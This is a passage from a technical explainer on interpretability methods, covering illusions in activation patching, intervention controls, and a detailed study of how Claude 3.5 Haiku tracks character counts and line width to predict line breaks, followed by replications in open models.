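Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives an object. They searched one layer's hidden neurons for a direction that changed the answer when patched. Patching all of those neurons had little effect on the answer, and most of the direction's effect disappeared when they removed the component that the layer's output weights map to zero. Each layer has 3,072 hidden neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so its output weights map at least 2,304 dimensions to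 zero. Makelov and colleagues also showed a case in which subspace patching did identify a plausible mechanism.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion also applies to good explanations. For example, suppose h = (x, x) and the output is h₁. The first neuron carries the information, but its direction, (1, 0), is still the sum of a disconnected direction, (0, 1), and a dormant one, (1, −1). Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

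The reply is right that splitting a direction into such parts can't by itself show that an explanation is wrong. But the three-neuron example still shows that the output alone isn't enough to infer a mechanism. The risk of error is greatest when researchers search for the subspace with the largest effect on behaviour. Fitting a manifold to natural activations before intervening makes it less likely that the effect comes from a dormant pathway.

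In their work on divergent representations, Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. They also add a training penalty that keeps intervened activations closer to natural ones. This reduces the risk, but a small departure can still be pernicious if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

### Controls for an intervention

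Random subspaces of the same size are a standard control, but they can be too weak a comparison. A random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains on average 0.05% of the squared length of a change in activations, so patching it will usually do almost nothing. A stricter control draws planes from the high-variance directions of natural activations and scales each change to the same length as the real one. For manifold steering, a curve through the same centroids in the wrong order can test whether the order matters.

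Off-target measures should include general fluency and concepts that share dimensions with the edited one. After a weekday edit, for example, the investigator could ask the model about the month, the year and the people in the text. Some changes in the answers may be legitimate consequences of a different day, so the investigator should compare them with the changes that occur when the prompt itself names a different day.

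Distance from natural activations is also worth reporting, with the distance between held-out natural activations and their nearest neighbours as the baseline, but this distance can't identify the mechanism. In the three-neuron example, natural activations lie on the line (x, 0, x). The misleading patch is 1.22 from this line. Patching only the third neuron, which actually carries the information, gives (1, 0, 3), which is 1.41 from the line. The misleading patch is closer, which is consistent with what Liu and Chen found in language models with planted pathways.

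The states of individual components are more informative here. The second neuron is 0 on every natural input and 1 after the misleading patch. Resetting it to 0 returns the output to 1, so the patch's effect depended on a state that the network never reaches on natural inputs. The same reset does not change the effect of patching the third neuron.

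## A full worked case: how a language model decides to break a line

Source code, emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width. A language model continuing such a text has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit, but its input tokens don't come with character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains much of how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The study uses most of the steps described so far, from finding candidate features to testing them by intervention.

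### The task and a false start

The main example has lines of at most 50 characters, and its unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". This line has 42 characters. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the next token should be a newline. Haiku gives a newline a probability of 0.79. In a second version about element 50, "tin" fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

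The model needs three numbers: the character count so far, the line width and the length of the next word. The text doesn't state the width, and each earlier line break shows only that one word fitted and the next didn't. The two complete lines in the example have 49 and 47 characters, which is compatible with any limit from 49 to 52, so a line of 51 characters might or might not fit.

To get labelled data, the researchers removed the newlines from a collection of prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. This gave every token a known character count and line width. By the third line of a text, Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

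The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. Their probes targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of token position and line width, and they didn't expect the model to represent the width only on newline tokens. An attribution graph for the aluminum example gave them better targets. They built it from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose features can span several layers. In the graph, features for the current position and for the previous line's width feed into features for the distance to the edge. These distance features combine with features for the planned next word to make a newline more likely.

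### Four views of the character count

The count at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token itself. Gurnee and colleagues described its representation in Haiku's early layers in four ways:

1. **Ten features.** Each one fires over a range of counts, and two or three are active at a time. On the word "called", for example, one active feature covers counts of about 35–55 and another about 45–65. The ranges get wider as the count grows.
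2. **A six-dimensional subspace.** The researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The first six principal components of these averages hold 95% of their variance.
3. **A curve.** Within that subspace, the 150 averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components.
4. **150 probes.** Each probe is a classifier for one value of the count. Together they estimate the count with a typical error of five characters.

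The ten features tile the curve, and a reconstruction from them alone follows it closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, which is evidence against the ever finer tiling that Michaud and colleagues worried about, at least for this concept. Some features still split. Three covered counts of about 20–45, but one fired at every line width, one responded more to wide lines, and one responded more to tokens near the edge.

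Each view is useful for a different job. The features needed no labels, so they helped identify what to investigate. The subspace is the easiest to ablate or patch, the curve shows what a linear map does to every count at once, and the probes can be used to examine the weights of individual model components.

### Why a good linear probe doesn't show a line

A linear regression from the activations after layer 1 to the count gives an R² of 0.985. An investigator who had not yet found the curve might take this as strong evidence that the count lies along one direction.

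However, a semicircle would give almost the same result. If the counts from 1 to 150 were evenly spaced along half a circle, the best linear probe would read the coordinate along the diameter, with an R² of 96/π⁴, or 0.986. A high R² shows that some projection rises roughly in step with the count, which is true of many curves. For counts spread evenly over this range, an R² of 0.985 also leaves a typical error of about five characters, which matters because the word "tin" is only three characters long.

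A line also has disadvantages for a network. If neighbouring counts have to be a distance δ apart to stay distinguishable despite noise, a line through 150 counts must be 149δ long, but the model's normalisation steps limit how far large activations can spread. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while all its points stay at a similar distance from the origin.

Comparing two counts is also harder if the model represents them along a single direction. The dot product between a character count of 42 and a line width of 50 would be proportional to 42 × 50 = 2,100. A count of 21 and a width of 100 give the same product, so the dot product can't distinguish a line with 8 characters left from one with 79.

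### Ripples and ringing

Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of nearby counts and at right angles to all others. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but Haiku uses about six. To see what this compression does, Gurnee and colleagues placed 150 points around a circle, gave them this ideal pattern of similarities, and kept only the five most important dimensions.

The principal components are again waves, so the five dimensions hold a constant, one wave that goes round once and one that goes round twice, the last two with a sine and a cosine each. If the ideal similarity has a narrow peak, these components have nearly equal weight. Two points separated by an angle θ then have a similarity of about

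(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

The similarity is 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 72, −0.25 at 104, 0 at 144 and 0.2 at 180. The peak has widened to about 30 counts on each side, and beyond it the similarity falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing". In three dimensions, the same compression makes the curve ripple.

Ringing is interference between values of one concept. A detector that points at one count should read 0 when the true count is on the far side of the circle, but with five dimensions it reads 0.2. A token has only one character count, so two counts can't occur together and corrupt each other's contribution, unlike a weekday and a month. Ringing can instead create a false second peak in the detector's response.

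PCA produces waves easily, so ripples in a PCA plot are weak evidence by themselves. But the rebound also appears in the cosine similarities between Haiku's average activations, between its probes and between its feature directions. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve with ringing. They describe the ripples as optimal, but this holds for the similarity pattern they chose, and they don't show that line breaking requires exactly that pattern.

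### Building the count

The model computes the count with attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head turns the current token's activation into a vector called a query and each earlier token's activation into a vector called a key. The head copies more from tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query.

Five heads in the first layer do most of the counting. One of them attends to the last newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. The average token has about four characters, so while the head attends to the newline, it writes an estimate of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. If its range is eight tokens and the newline is no longer in it, at least 12 tokens have passed, and the estimate is about 12 × 4 = 48. The head then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than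 average.

Other heads switch over at different distances. Each head's output lies almost along a single ray, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding heads from the second layer, for a total of 11, raises this to 0.97.

### Aligning two manifolds to find the edge

The model represents the line width on a separate curve at the newline tokens. To detect the end of the line, it has to compare that width with the character count on the current token. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that make this comparison by aligning the two curves.

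For a simplified version, suppose that the head's query and key weights bring both curves onto the same circle, with two degrees per character. A rotation by 16 degrees moves every count forward by eight characters. A count of 42 then lands on a width of 50, and a count of 92 lands on a width of 100. If c is the count and k the width, the dot product is

cos(2(k − c − 8)°),

which depends only on k − c, the number of characters remaining. The head attends most strongly to the newline when eight characters remain, whatever the width.

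Haiku's curves have more dimensions, which makes the peak narrower, but the principle is the same. In the residual stream, the probes for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, and even then their cosine is only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues report in the archival version of the study that the boundary head's query and key weights raise the cosine to almost 1 and match each count best with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure. The boundary head's similarities also show ringing, but the weaker peaks are unimportant because the head exponentiates its scores before dividing up its attention.

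Someone who measured only the principal angles between the two spans in the residual stream could miss this relationship. Two concepts may share few dimensions there and still overlap almost perfectly in the coordinates that one attention head uses.

One head isn't enough to measure the distance. In the simplified version, 5 and 11 characters remaining give the same score because both are three away from the peak. One of Haiku's boundary heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets. One head's output varies most when 0–10 or 15–20 characters remain, another's when 10–20 remain, and a third's when 5–15 remain. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum is a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances.

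### Keeping two numbers apart for the final decision

The model still has to compare the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations near the end of the network for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and curve only moderately.

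If we ignore the curvature, the sum for r remaining characters and a token of length l is the point (r, l). Counting the space before the word, this is (8, 9) in the aluminum example and (8, 4) for "tin". The straight line r = l separates the cases that need a break from those that don't.

If both numbers increased along the same axis, their sum would be ambiguous. Eight remaining characters and a token of length 4 would give 12, as would four remaining characters and a token of length 8, but only the first token fits. Orthogonal subspaces avoid this ambiguity and keep both numbers readable. Storing the length with a negative sign on the shared axis would also avoid it, since the sum would be r − l, but only that difference could be read.

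On real text, the flat boundary derived from these averages predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, so a random token before a break scores higher than a random token elsewhere 91% of the time. Some of the error comes from the labels, which are based on the length of the true next word, because Haiku may have predicted a different word.

The boundary is also defined for a single, known next word. The model might instead move probability to the newline from every candidate word that is too long to fit. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. The distributions were quite different, so Haiku doesn't seem to use this general mechanism.

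### Ablations and substituted counts

Given this geometry, removing the count should make the model worse at predicting newlines but not other tokens, and changing the count should move the line break.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the first by setting the leading components of the count averages to zero at one early layer. The loss rose substantially only when the next token was a newline. They compared this with removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Other concepts might share the removed dimensions, but they considered this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token.

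For the second prediction, they changed the count in the aluminum example to a chosen value c by replacing its activation a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average activation for count c. Like the edit that adds Thursday minus Monday, this leaves any other contribution in the same subspace unchanged. The researchers made the change at three neighbouring early layers and on the last two tokens, keeping the counts of the two tokens consistent with each other. Restricting the edit to the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a newline.

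Repeating both experiments on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining gave similar results. Together, these tests support the proposed mechanism at two stages. The ablations cover many texts, whereas both substitution experiments used the aluminum example, so they show that the edit can work, but not how reliably.

### Visual illusions

The researchers also used the mechanism to design misleading inputs. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to the characters @@ in git diffs, which list changes to code. In a diff, @@ marks a place where a count might sensibly restart. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the aluminum example without changing the line length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the newline reliably.

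To see whether any odd insertion would disrupt the newline prediction, the researchers tried 180 two-character sequences. Most left newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it were mostly code delimiters such as >>, }} and ||, and the disruption tended to be larger when the insertion drew more attention from the counting heads. The illusion also worked when they asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

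Unlike patching, this test runs the unmodified model on actual text, so the effect can't depend on an artificial internal state. But the inserted text is unusual, and the relation with attention is a correlation across sequences.

### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues think that the ten features and the curve describe the same representation, but that the curve is much simpler. They call the extra complexity of the feature description a "complexity tax". Describing the boundary head with features alone takes a long list of interactions between count features and width features, while describing it with curves takes only one rotation.

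Avoiding this extra complexity took a lot of manual work, even though character count is an unusually convenient concept, a known number that a program can label and vary. Fitting a curve is much harder when nobody knows the concept's coordinates, and the researchers relied on features alone for the more semantic steps, such as choosing "aluminum". They call their result an existence proof rather than a general recipe.

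Gurnee and colleagues also didn't establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty in its count, or what it does when the next word has several tokens.

### Replications in open models

Haiku's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat the original experiments. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same representation in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

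| Model | Best layer for a linear probe | R² | Variance in the first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The layers where the count was easiest to read came later than in Haiku, and in most models three components held nearly all the variance of the averages. A linear probe on Gemma 3 4B had an R² of only 0.49, yet the Gemma 3 models predicted 64–75% of newlines correctly. A low R² therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a count, just as a high R² doesn't show that the count lies on a line.

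Size alone didn't explain which models could do the task. GPT-2 XL predicted 20% of newlines correctly, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 64%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data matter more.

They also found that the curve's angle in the first two principal components makes a full turn about every 155 characters in the stronger models, close to the line width. This match is hard to interpret because PCA can produce waves whose length depends on the range of positions included.

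*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three leading components at layer 5 sharply increased the distance between predicted and correct line breaks, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had little or no effect.

Todd and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to bring its layer-5 activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct output. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error was still 12.9. Ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks reduced the error further, to 4.6, although the activations' fit to the helix barely improved (R² rose from 0.69 to 0.73). The helix matters for the task, but much of the improvement must come from changes outside it.

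Two curves also align in another model and task. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied Llama 3.1 70B as it wrote sentences with a requested number of words, and found three attention heads that responded at different distances from the end. In a related task with strings of equal length, these heads compared a curve for the current position with a curve for the target length, and the similarities between the curves showed ringing. When the researchers replaced the activations that stored a length of 30–50 characters with those for a length of 10–24, the model ended the next string near the shorter length. Two of the three researchers also led the Haiku study, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

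In Gemma 3 4B, the tiling may come partly from the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined eight transcoder features that each peaked at a particular position in the line. Each of seven closely matched the response curve of a single neuron. An extractor can therefore divide a curve into local detectors because the network's neurons already do.

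Automatic labels would have been a poor guide to these features. In public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, Sinii and Balagansky found features that peaked near positions 62 and 69, and the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features covered almost the whole line. The automatic descriptions often missed this sensitivity to position, though the researchers don't report how often. Even when Gurnee and colleagues read the examples themselves, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines until the researchers plotted the features' activations against the character count in the synthetic text.
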